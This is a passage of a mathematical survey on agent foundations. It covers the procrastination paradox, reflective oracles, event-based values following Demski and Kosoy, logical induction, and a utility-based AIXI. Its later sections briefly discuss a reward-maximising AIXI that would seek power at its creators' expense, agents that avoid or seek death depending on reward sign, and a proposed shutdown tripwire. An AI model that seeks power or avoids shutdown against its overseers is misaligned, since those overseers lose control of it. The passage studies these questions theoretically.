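3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is.
4. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this by checking the contradiction, but Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So if Tₙ is consistent, Tₙ₊₁ is too, and hence all the theories are.

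It follows that every extra axiom is true, so the theories are also sound.

Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough for a goal such as "a disaster never happens". If a program can simulate the world, and a consistent theory that includes PA proves that a disaster never happens, then none does. A finite calculation would reveal a disaster at any step t, so the theory would also prove that the disaster happened, and would be inconsistent. This reasoning does not work for a goal such as "someone eventually presses the button", because no finite calculation can refute that claim if it is false.

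Fallenstein and Soares extend this result to discounted utilities. An agent that wants to wait must prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. For any m, the utility of waiting is at most the discounted rewards from its first m steps plus all the remaining weight. For any n, the utility of pressing is at least the discounted rewards from its first n steps. Waiting is at least as good exactly when no upper bound on waiting is less than a lower bound on pressing. If a program can calculate the bounds exactly, this is a "never" statement, so a finite calculation would disprove it if it were false.

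The same translation works for any computable utility in a world that a program can simulate, because de Blanc's definition supplies the bounds. An agent with such a utility needs to know only that its successor's theory is consistent. Even Herreshoff's unsound theories could not mislead it about whether waiting is at least as good as pressing. The translation fails for the ever-pressed utility because the upper bound on the utility of waiting stays at 1 however long the agents wait, even though the true utility is 0.

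### Reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor constructed a version of the paradox that uses probabilities instead of proofs. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a number p and a program that outputs 0 or 1, the oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

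This freedom prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer.

Let Aᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses, and Bᵢ a program meant to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Write O(M, p) for the oracle's answer about program M and number p, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two programs satisfy these equations:

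- Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1)
- Bᵢ = 1 if Aᵢ = 1 or Bᵢ₊₁ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The first equation requires agent i to press if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. If that probability is 1, the oracle may give either answer, so the agent may press or wait.

Bᵢ evaluates the second equation by using the oracle to output 1 with the right probability, q, because running Bᵢ₊₁ would mean running Bᵢ₊₂, and so on without end. It tosses a fair coin and queries the oracle on whether q is greater than 1/2. If the coin lands heads, it outputs the answer. If tails, it tosses again and queries the oracle about 3/4 if the last answer was yes, or 1/4 if it was no, and it keeps halving the range until a coin lands heads. Its output is the first binary digit of q with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability q.

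Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that Aᵢ and Bᵢ output 1. The second equation becomes

bᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)bᵢ₊₁.

If bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, agent i must press, so aᵢ = 1 and therefore bᵢ = 1. If bᵢ₊₁ equals 1, then bᵢ = 1 whatever aᵢ is. So bᵢ = 1 for every i. But when every bᵢ is 1, the first equation does not restrict any aᵢ, so they can all be 0. Then nobody presses, even though the oracle's answers imply that someone presses with probability 1.

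If all the aᵢ are 0, the equation for bᵢ reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, which any constant satisfies. The equation relates each step only to the next and does not require the probabilities to match what eventually happens. The true probability of a press is the smallest solution. We can find it by calculating the probability of a press within the next k steps and letting k grow.

Suppose we replaced Bᵢ with a program that runs the agents from i onward in order and outputs 1 as soon as one presses. If no agent presses, this program never halts, and the standard definition of a reflective oracle does not restrict the oracle's answers about programs that never output anything. The oracle could therefore still give answers that lead every agent to wait.

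### What continuity repairs

Taylor credited Fallenstein with the suggestion of allowing only continuous utilities, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. The following example shows how this helps. Suppose a first press at step i is worth gⁱ, where g is between 0 and 1, and never pressing is worth 0. Let V(i) be the value of reaching step i with no press so far. The agent can press or wait, so

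V(i) = max(gⁱ, V(i + 1)).

The solutions of this equation are the functions V(i) = max(gⁱ, c), one for each constant c ≥ 0. V(i) approaches c as i grows, so an agent that uses a solution with c > 0 expects a benefit that no press will ever provide. The table shows how the agent's choice depends on c when g = 1/2.

| Step | Pressing now | Waiting, if c = 0 | Waiting, if c = 0.3 | Waiting, if c = 1 |
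|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.3 | 1 |

With c = 0, pressing is better at every step, so the agent presses at once. With c = 1, it waits forever. With c = 0.3, it presses at step 1, but if it did not press then, it would wait forever.

Continuity rules out every solution except the one with c = 0, which is V(i) = gⁱ. After n steps without a press, no continuation is worth more than gⁿ⁺¹, so V must tend to 0. Under the remaining solution, the agent presses at once.

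Without discounting, g = 1 and the equation becomes V(i) = max(1, V(i + 1)). Any constant of at least 1 satisfies it. Since no history is worth more than 1, the constant must be 1, which is the correct value because the agent can always still press. But at every step, waiting has the same value as pressing, so even an agent with the correct values has no reason to prefer pressing and may wait forever.

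A more general argument shows that this cannot happen if the utility is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Let V be the highest expected utility the agent can still achieve after a given prefix, and suppose the agent always chooses an action that keeps V the same on average. V cannot exceed the highest utility among the prefix's continuations. By upper semicontinuity, that highest utility falls to the utility of the actual history as the prefix grows. The agent's expected utility is therefore at least the initial value of V, so its policy is optimal. With the ever-pressed utility, by contrast, V stays at 1 along 0000…, but that history has utility 0.

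Discounting also fixes the version with the reflective oracle. Suppose a press now is worth 1, and the value of everything from the next step onward is multiplied by g < 1. Agent i then asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability g × bᵢ₊₁, where bᵢ₊₁ is now the discounted value from the next step onward, measured at that step. This probability is at most g, so the oracle must answer no, and every agent presses, whichever reflective oracle they use.

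Taylor hoped that continuity would allow a proof of a general optimality result for reflective oracles. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved one in 2016 for discounted rewards whose weights have a finite total, and Leike's thesis includes it. For any environment that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate, some such program can compute an optimal policy, possibly with some random choices. The theorem covers the usual discounted rewards but not every continuous utility.

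A continuous utility function does not make an unreliable theory safe. If an agent's theory is inconsistent, the agent can prove that any action is at least as good as any other, whatever its utility function.

### Does the chain need an end?

A commenter on Taylor's post compared the agents' reasoning to a proof by induction with no base case. Each agent shows that a later agent will press the button if the next agent's reasoning is correct, but no agent's reasoning is correct independently of the others. The commenter argued that the problem disappears if the relation between agents and their successors is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. The relation is well-founded in a finite universe. The first agent could also make it well-founded, for example by setting a counter to 100 and requiring every agent that waits to lower it by at least 1, so that an agent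 that finds the counter at 0 has to press.

The counter can also start at an infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the whole numbers, and the smallest infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number. A counter at ω + 5 can go down to ω in five steps, but the next agent that waits must lower it to some whole number, which then serves as a deadline. A descending chain of ordinals can be arbitrarily long but never infinite. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* uses ordinals to express goals that the agents must achieve eventually, by a deadline they can put off choosing for some time.

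The commenter's diagnosis is right, and a well-founded order does guarantee a press. However, it limits how long agents can keep trusting their successors, which is a serious drawback for a system that should be able to improve itself indefinitely. Fallenstein's endless series of theories shows that this limit isn't always necessary. The theories are all sound because each proves only that the next is consistent. A well-founded order is most useful for "eventually" goals, where consistency is not enough.

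Another commenter on the same post doubted that the paradox mattered, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and real agents are unlikely to face them. A small risk of interruption works like a discount factor and removes the paradox for an agent that takes the risk into account. If there is a 1% chance at every step that everything ends before the next agent can act, waiting gives an expected utility of at most 0.99, while pressing gives 1.

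The usual reply is that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this has not captured how people reason. This is a good reason to test formal theories against the paradox, but it does not show that a real machine would ever delay this way. More practically, an unsound theory can also prove false "eventually" statements about ordinary programs. An agent that relied on such a proof might keep waiting for a search that will never finish, even if the agent itself will be shut down after finitely many steps.

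### A puzzle about trust, not about preferences

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* instead uses the button as an example of a reasonable preference whose utility function is uncomputable, and the example needs only one agent. In the procrastination paradox, the agents never need to compute the utility of a history, because each relies on a proof about what its successors will do.

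The two problems therefore need different solutions. Agents with sound theories cannot all delay forever, but the ever-pressed utility remains uncomputable for them. An agent that values the event "someone presses" directly does not need to compute a utility from a whole history, but it may still delay forever if it relies on a logical inductor that keeps predicting a later press.

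## Valuing events instead of whole histories

To choose between pressing the button and waiting, an agent needs to know how good each option is on average, given what it has seen so far, but it does not need the utility of any complete history. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski therefore proposes that agents evaluate events, which are propositions they can think about, such as "I press today" or "nobody has pressed yet". A program may be able to compute the value of every such event even if those values come from an uncomputable utility function on histories.

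### The view Demski attacks

Demski gives the name "reductive utility" to a combination of three tenets:

1. A rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. This utility function is computable.

If utility depends only on physical configurations, the utility function has to determine from basic physical facts whether a world contains beauty or consciousness, so it needs a detector for each thing the agent values. The usual argument for computability is that an agent has to use its utility function in calculations. Demski adds that the assumption comes naturally to people who already take beliefs and physical laws to be computable.

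In a later comment, Demski admitted that the post sets up a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. One can reject complete physical worlds and still require utility to be computable. Demski argues that this requirement loses its appeal once the values of events are treated as basic, because the utility function on worlds is then only something a theorist might reconstruct from those values.

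### The Jeffrey–Bolker rule

The axioms of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker start from events instead of whole histories. We can combine events with "and", "or" and "not". A world would be an event that leaves no question open, but the axioms assume that we can always add detail, so no such event exists. Cylinder sets also have this property, since every prefix has longer continuations.

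Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E). For any other event A that divides E into two parts of positive probability, the values must satisfy

V(E) = [V(E and A) × P(E and A) + V(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Given a utility function and a probability measure on histories, expected utility conditional on an event always satisfies this rule. But the rule can be stated without referring to histories, and an agent can check it for a few events at a time.

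The value of an event depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. Alex Mennen objected in the comments that we often can't say which of two events is better without a probability distribution, because each may include both very good and very bad outcomes. Mennen also suspected that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework builds in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, whether or not the action causes the good outcome. Demski called this a fair point, but noted that James Joyce, a leading advocate of the rival causal theory, also favours the framework.

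### The button with numbers

Demski illustrates the proposal with an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. The agent initially gives probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ to first pressing at step t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and the agent gives the remaining 1/2 to never pressing.

Suppose n steps have passed without a press. The prior probability of this was 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where the 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ is the probability that the first press comes later. The probability that the agent will ever press is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ divided by 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which simplifies to 1/(2ⁿ + 1). If this probability is p, the value is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

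| Steps without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The values obey the averaging rule. At the start, the agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing at step 1, which is worth 10, and 3/4 to not pressing then, which is worth −3.33. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, as in the first row.

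These values converge to the true utility on every history. They jump to 10 at the first press, and on 0000… they fall towards −10. A very simple program can compute the value of every prefix, even though no program can compute the utility from the history. The agent also makes the right choice, since pressing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth less.

### Kosoy's random program

In a review of the post, Kosoy asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the relevant conditional expectations are computable. Demski's example has this property, but Kosoy pointed out that this depends on the chosen probabilities.

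Suppose someone chooses a program at random by tossing a fair coin for each symbol the machine reads, and the button goes down at step n if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. A program that halts within n steps has read at most n symbols. We can therefore find the probability of a press in the first n steps by running the machine for n steps on each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of coin tosses and counting how many halt. So a program can compute the probability of every prefix, as in Demski's example.

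The probability that anyone ever presses is the probability that a random program halts. This number, known as Chaitin's constant or Ω, is uncomputable because computing it would solve the halting problem, as would computing the sum of Specker's weights. With payoffs of 10 and −10, the expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable.

The probability of a later press remains uncomputable even after we watch the button for n steps and see no press. If Sₙ is the probability of a press in the first n steps, the probability of a later press, given none so far, is (Ω − Sₙ)/(1 − Sₙ). Sₙ is a fraction we can calculate, so computing this probability for any single n would give us Ω.

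An agent that can press the button itself does not need to know Ω, because pressing at once is worth 10 whatever the program does. Ω matters when the agent must either accept a sure payoff between −10 and 10 or leave the button to the random program. To choose correctly for every rational payoff in that range, the agent would have to approximate Ω to any desired precision.

### When a program can compute expected utility

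A belief is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any prefix to within any error bound. If the utility is also computable, so is the expected utility. When the utility program runs with tolerance ε, Kőnig's lemma implies that there is a length H such that the program never reads more than H symbols of any history. It therefore prints a single answer for each prefix of length H, and that answer is within ε of the utility of every continuation. There are finitely many such prefixes, so we can multiply each answer by the prefix's probability and add up the results. This gives the expected utility to within ε, plus an error from approximating the probabilities that we can make as small as we like. For the discounted utility with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a precision of 0.01 takes seven steps and hence 128 prefixes.

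Computable utility is sufficient but not necessary. A more general condition follows from a lemma about integrals in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch, 2011). The condition is that, given any error bound, a program can find a function that depends on only finitely many symbols and whose average distance from the utility, under the agent's belief, is within that bound.

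This condition explains why the two examples differ. In both, we can replace "someone ever presses" with "someone presses in the first m steps". Under Demski's probabilities, the replacement is wrong with probability 1/2ᵐ⁺¹, so we know how large m must be for a given accuracy. Under Kosoy's, it is wrong with probability Ω − Sₘ, which also shrinks to zero, but no program can compute how fast. So the expected value of the ever-pressed utility is computable if a program can bound the probability of a very late first press. For example, if an agent expects at least a 1% chance of a press at every step, whatever has happened so far, the probability of no press in the first m steps is at most 0.99ᵐ.

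Demski also made the general claim, without a detailed proof, that computable values of events need not come from a computable utility function. The button example already shows this for Demski's probabilities. A construction by Hoyrup and colleagues, restated here in terms of the button, proves something stronger. Suppose a fair coin determines each step, and all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the first press comes at step n and program n halts after exactly k steps, the utility is the symbol at step n + k, either 0 or 1. If program n never halts, or if the button is never pressed, the utility is 1/2.

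An algorithm can calculate the value of every prefix exactly. For a prefix of length m with its first press at step n, it runs program n for m − n steps. If program n halts in that time, the prefix contains the symbol that determines the utility. If program n would halt later, the value is 1/2 because the deciding symbol is a coin toss that hasn't happened yet, and if it never halts, the utility is 1/2 anyway. A prefix with no press also has value 1/2. But the history whose only press is at step n has utility 0 if program n halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so computing the utility of whole histories would solve the halting problem.

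In this example, no program can approximate the utility even on average. Among histories with their first press at step n, the average distance between the utility and 1/2 is 1/2 if program n halts and 0 otherwise, so a good enough approximation would again solve the halting problem. The ever-pressed utility is much easier to approximate on average. Under a fair coin, it equals 1 with probability 1, so a program that always answers 1 has an average error of zero.

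Computable values still restrict the utility somewhat. If the utility is bounded, by Lévy's zero-one law the values of longer and longer prefixes of a history converge to the history's utility with probability 1. So a program can approximate the utility in the limit, except perhaps on a set of histories with probability zero.

### Estimates from below, and beliefs in general

Suppose a utility is lower-semicomputable and never negative. For each k, we run the estimating program for k steps on every prefix of length k and take its latest estimate, or 0 if it hasn't printed one. Under a computable belief, the average of these estimates is a lower bound that rises towards the expected utility as k grows. Kosoy's example shows that in general we can't do better than such lower bounds, so we may never be able to rank two actions.

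Under the ever-pressed utility, no computable agent can always choose even a nearly best action. Suppose action A presses the button with probability 1/2, and action B runs some program M and presses the button if M halts. Then A has expected utility 1/2, and B has expected utility 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always chose an action less than 1/2 worse than the best would choose B exactly when M halts, which no program can do for every M. If expected utilities are computable, an agent can always find a nearly best action among finitely many by calculating each value precisely enough.

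If one program can compute the expected utility under every belief, given as an endless table of prefix probabilities, then the utility function must be computable. To compute the utility of a history h, we give the program the belief that h is certain to happen. Each entry in the table is 1 if h begins with that prefix and 0 otherwise, so we can fill in the table while reading h. The expected utility under this belief is the utility of h, so the program computes the utility of h.

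Forbidding certainty does not change the result if utilities lie between 0 and 1. If h has probability 1 − δ and the remaining δ is spread over all histories by coin tosses, the expected utility differs from the utility of h by at most δ, which can be as small as we like.

The requirement that one program handle every belief, including uncomputable ones, matters. A utility of 1 on a single uncomputable history and 0 on all others is discontinuous and hence uncomputable, but its expected value is 0 under every computable belief. This is because a computable belief must give that history probability zero. If the probability were positive, the history would eventually account for nearly all the probability of its own prefixes, and a program could generate the rest of it by always following the more likely next symbol. Allowing only computable beliefs does not remove the problem for the ever-pressed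 utility, because Kosoy's belief is computable.

### Giving up countable additivity

In an exchange with another commenter, Demski answers this kind of difficulty by dropping countable additivity, a standard rule of probability. The rule requires the probability of "someone ever presses" to equal the sum of the probabilities of a first press at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on. Demski considers it the root of the computational problem. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not impose the rule, and Demski argues that an agent could not enforce it by adjusting only finitely many of its beliefs.

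Without the rule, the probability that the button is ever pressed must still be at least the probability that it is pressed in the first n steps, for every n. In Kosoy's example, it can therefore be any number from Ω to 1. If an agent chooses 1, its values are computable and satisfy the averaging rule, but they no longer depend on how likely the random program is to halt. The agent would turn down a sure payoff of 9.9 to leave the button to that program, even after a million steps without a press.

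The same thing can happen in Demski's example if the probability of "ever" is raised from 1/2 to 3/4 while the probability of a first press at step t stays at 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. The first-press probabilities still add up to 1/2, so the extra 1/4 is assigned to a press that happens at no particular step. After 1, 2 and 3 steps without a press, the probability of ever pressing is 2/3, 3/5 and 5/9, and it never falls below 1/2. On the history 0000…, the value starts at 5 and approaches 0, but the utility is −10.

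*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) describes what such beliefs allow. Gaifman's condition, the corresponding rule in logic, requires the probability that some x has property F to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n named objects has it. The condition holds exactly when the "non-separating" interpretations together have probability zero. In such an interpretation, two functions can differ even though they agree on every argument we can name. For example, the record of presses could differ from a record with no presses, even though the two agree at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on.

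If an agent's beliefs about arithmetic satisfy Gaifman's condition and it is certain of simple numerical facts, it must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. These probabilities are much worse than uncomputable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can even define them, because by Tarski's theorem none can define arithmetical truth.

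Dropping the condition helps, but it does not make the probabilities computable. Mercier and colleagues study a weaker framework based on what is provable, in which arithmetic can define some of the probabilities. To see why no program can compute them, suppose one could calculate, to within 1/4, probabilities that are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. We could then write a program D that calculates the probability of "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always halts, so the axioms prove what it outputs. If D outputs 1, the true probability is 1 and the calculated one is at least 3/4, so D should have output 0. If D outputs 0, the true probability is 0 and the calculated one is at most 1/4, so D should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can calculate these probabilities to within 1/4.

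So an agent that reasons about arithmetic, or about programs in general, cannot compute coherent probabilities for everything it can express, even if those probabilities need not be countably additive. It has to use estimates that become coherent over time.

### Utility as a logically uncertain quantity

Logical induction provides such estimates, and Demski prefers it to the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) interprets a logical inductor's probabilities as market prices. The traders are the betting strategies that must not be able to make unlimited profits from the inductor. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the inductor sets new prices, while a slow process of deduction lists more theorems.

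The price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a higher one. In the limit, theorems have price 1, refutable statements have price 0, and the prices of incompatible statements add like probabilities. A statement that the axioms cannot refute has a limiting price above 0. If its price approached 0 instead, a trader with $1 could buy one share for 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, another for 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1, and no proof from the axioms would ever rule out that they all pay.

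In this framework, utility is a logically uncertain variable, meaning a quantity to which a formula provably assigns a single value, whether or not anyone can work out that value. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value with precision k is the average price of the k statements X > 0, X > 1/k, …, X > (k − 1)/k. If X is 1 when someone presses and 0 otherwise, each statement is equivalent to "someone presses", and the expected value comes to match that statement's price. A program can calculate the expected value on any given day, so the agent always has a number to act on.

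However, the expected values can converge to the wrong number. Take Ω as the variable, and suppose the axioms can define Ω and prove only true statements about which programs halt. For every rational q below Ω, running enough programs proves that Ω > q, so this statement's price tends to 1. But the axioms cannot prove upper bounds arbitrarily close to Ω, because a program could then compute Ω by searching through proofs. So there is an interval just above Ω where the axioms cannot refute "Ω > q" for any q. Each of these statements has a positive limiting price, so the limiting expected value is too high. Kosoy doubted that logical induction would solve the problem of uncomputable utilities, and in this case it does not.

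Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program never halts, the inductor learns not to expect it to halt within any computable time limit. But if the axioms can't prove that the program never halts, the inductor's limiting probability that it ever halts is positive. The inductor then resembles the agent that gives "ever" a higher probability than all the individual steps together.

### Waiting for a search that never ends

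Demski admits that an agent of this kind could delay forever. In the simple button problem, it presses the button immediately if it has any doubt about pressing later. But if waiting has some real benefit, it may wait at every step while believing that it will eventually act. Demski compares this belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is consistent but false of the ordinary numbers.

For example, suppose pressing a button is worth 10 before a certain search finishes and 15 afterwards, while never pressing it is worth −10. The search will never finish, but the agent's axioms cannot prove this, and its probability that the search finishes settles at 0.9. Waiting for the search has an expected value of 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 12.5, so the agent waits at every step and ends up with −10. Setting a deadline does not seem worthwhile either, because the agent has learned that the search is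 very unlikely to finish before any deadline it can compute, so waiting until then and pressing anyway is worth only about 10.

Any positive limit p for the probability has the same effect as 0.9 if the prize for pressing after the search is larger than (20 − 10p)/p. With p = 0.1, a prize of 200 would be enough.

Discounting removes this trap, much as in Kosoy's reply about the search for a fast algorithm. A success after some long delay T would add too little to matter, and the inductor learns that the search won't finish in the next T steps, so the agent eventually presses.

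Demski treats endless delay as an alignment problem, since the people who built a system that delays forever might strongly object to its behaviour. In a reply to Kosoy, Demski suggested that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will delay forever, so human judgement has to be the standard. If people see what the system is doing and tell it to press the button now, the system is misaligned, and its training should take such feedback into account. This feedback may well stop a particular system from waiting too long, but it relies on people to notice the mistake, and they can't always tell whether a search will finish either.

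### Where the values come from

An agent that does not calculate values from a utility function needs another source for them. John Wentworth argued in the comments that people usually make decisions without evaluating utility. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war from everything he knows, but he can tell that some actions make victory more likely. Someone who finds a $100 bill can pick it up without first deciding what to spend it on. We compare options locally, using rough values for their immediate effects.

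Demski agreed that people choose this way but replied that the rough values have to come from somewhere. A Go program like AlphaGo also relies on quick estimates of positions, but it learned them from feedback on finished games, which requires being able to tell who won. One might therefore still think that an agent must be able to compute the utility of fully specified outcomes, even if it rarely does so.

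This reply works well for Go, where every game ends. But nobody observes a complete infinite history, so feedback can only concern prefixes. For the ever-pressed utility, such feedback can confirm that a press has happened but not that none ever will, so an agent that learned only from confirmed outcomes would never see an example of a history in which nobody presses. The reply shows that learned values need some observable basis, but not that the utility function must be computable.

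Demski also described how feedback might work in a market that trades shares in utility itself. If the agent receives discounted rewards, the shares can pay out a little at a time as the rewards arrive. If there is no feedback, the shares still have a price, as collector's items do, and trading makes the prices more consistent with one another. With payouts, observations determine the value more and more precisely, but a discounted utility with known weights is computable anyway. Without payouts, the market gives no reason to expect the price to reflect whether anyone will press the button.

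Demski allows uncomputable utilities to avoid ruling out preferences that people may have. Kosoy doubts that we need them, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly first. Demski is right that an agent can have computable values without a computable utility function, so requiring that an agent be able to calculate with its values does not justify tenet 3. But Kosoy is right that the proposal is incomplete. It still lacks a rule for updating the values of events with some guarantee of how well the agent will do, and coherence alone provides no such guarantee for an agent that wants the button pressed.

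## AIXI with a utility function over histories

An agent that values events directly still needs a rule for changing those values as it learns. AIXI, the idealised agent at the centre of Hutter's theory, has one. It assigns a probability to every environment that a program can approximate from below, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function over histories. The main difficulty is that AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the interpretation of the missing probability can change which action is best.

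### The universal mixture

Each of AIXI's percepts consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν gives each prefix x a number ν(x), the probability that the percepts in x appear if the agent takes the actions in x. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities are lower-semicomputable. Each one has a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

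ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

The usual weight on an environment ν is 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments get more weight.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the original version in 1964 for predicting sequences, without actions. Solomonoff's prior M gives a prefix x the probability that a universal machine, fed coin tosses, prints something that begins with x. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe how to approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2ˡ whenever a program of length l has finished printing x.

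Such a mixture learns well because it dominates every member of its class, meaning that M(x) is at least w(ν) × ν(x) for every ν and every x. However much data arrives, the probability M assigns to it is therefore at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true environment. If a computable probability measure μ generates the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K(μ). This sum is finite, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

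A mixture of all computable predictors is not itself computable, because no computable predictor dominates them all. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) relates this problem to two requirements from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He held that a universal predictor should match every predictor in some class and also be a legitimate predictor itself. Suppose M were computable and dominated every computable predictor. A program could then generate a binary sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which M gives a probability below 2/3. M's probability for the first t symbols would be less than (2/3)ᵗ, which tends to 0. But some computable predictor gives this sequence probability 1, so dominance would keep M's probability at or above that predictor's positive weight. The class of lower-semicomputable predictors, by contrast, does contain a member that dominates all the others.

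### Where the missing probability comes from

Some programs in this larger class print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can filter them out. For any program P, there is a predictor that prints one percept, runs P, and then prints percepts forever if P halts. An algorithm that could recognise the predictors with endless output would therefore solve the halting problem.

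The probabilities of the possible next symbols can therefore add up to less than the probability of the prefix, which makes ξ a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter call the shortfall the semimeasure loss:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over all symbols a that could come next. In their simplest example, the empty prefix has probability 1 and each binary prefix of length n ≥ 1 has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The prefixes 0 and 1 then have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability goes missing before the first symbol and none after it.

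Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, keeping only the contributions of programs that print forever gives a mixture that is not even limit-computable, although it can be done without identifying those programs.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that any semimeasure that gives the empty prefix probability 1 also corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure P on a larger space, which contains both infinite histories and finite ones. A finite history is a record that stops, and the probability that the record stops right after x is L(x). In the example above, P gives probability 1/2 to the empty record and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite histories.

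### Adding up rewards when a history can end

AIXI normally maximises a discounted sum of rewards. If histories can end, there are two ways to calculate the expected sum, and they can give different results.

Hutter's original definition, the iterative value, is the limit of the expected total reward over the first m steps as m grows. It counts only histories that reach step m. The recursive value adds up the expected reward of each step separately, so a reward counts even if the history ends right after it.

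Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an example in which the original, iterative definition of value fails. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. If the first step has weight 1/2, the recursive values are 0.5 and 0.005. The iterative value of the first action is 0, because no history that begins with it reaches step 2. An agent that uses the iterative value therefore chooses the second action and gives up nearly all the available reward. Leike and Hutter consider the recursive value the correct one, and it is the standard value in what follows.

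### Utilities for records that stop

Wyeth and Hutter want AIXI to be able to pursue goals other than an external reward, partly for safety. An AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Their utility function u assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history. The value of a policy in an environment is the expectation of u under the measure P that the policy and environment together determine. Utility-based AIXI is a policy that maximises this value under the universal mixture.

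A further assumption is that u is continuous, where a prefix's continuations include histories that end. A history that ends early can have any utility, but one that ends very late must have nearly the same utility as going on forever, which rules out the finite bonus for living forever. With continuity, an optimal policy exists by the same kind of compactness argument as before.

### Missing probability as death

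In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies. If the environment returns no percept, the policy has no input and can take no further action.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises discounted rewards, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. This is because each step in such a state adds zero to the expected sum, as a missing step does. So the agent acts as if death were worth 0, although nobody specified that value in its goal.

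This makes the position of zero important, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

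AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate tends to 0 along the history AIXI actually experiences, whatever the true risk is, although it can stay high for actions AIXI has not taken. For example, suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 1/2 at every step, and a second hypothesis describes the same world without the deaths. Each step the agent survives doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, so after 20 steps they have risen by a factor of about a million. This is correct Bayesian updating, since long survival is evidence of safety, but the rare agents that survive for long in a deadly world will greatly underestimate their risk.

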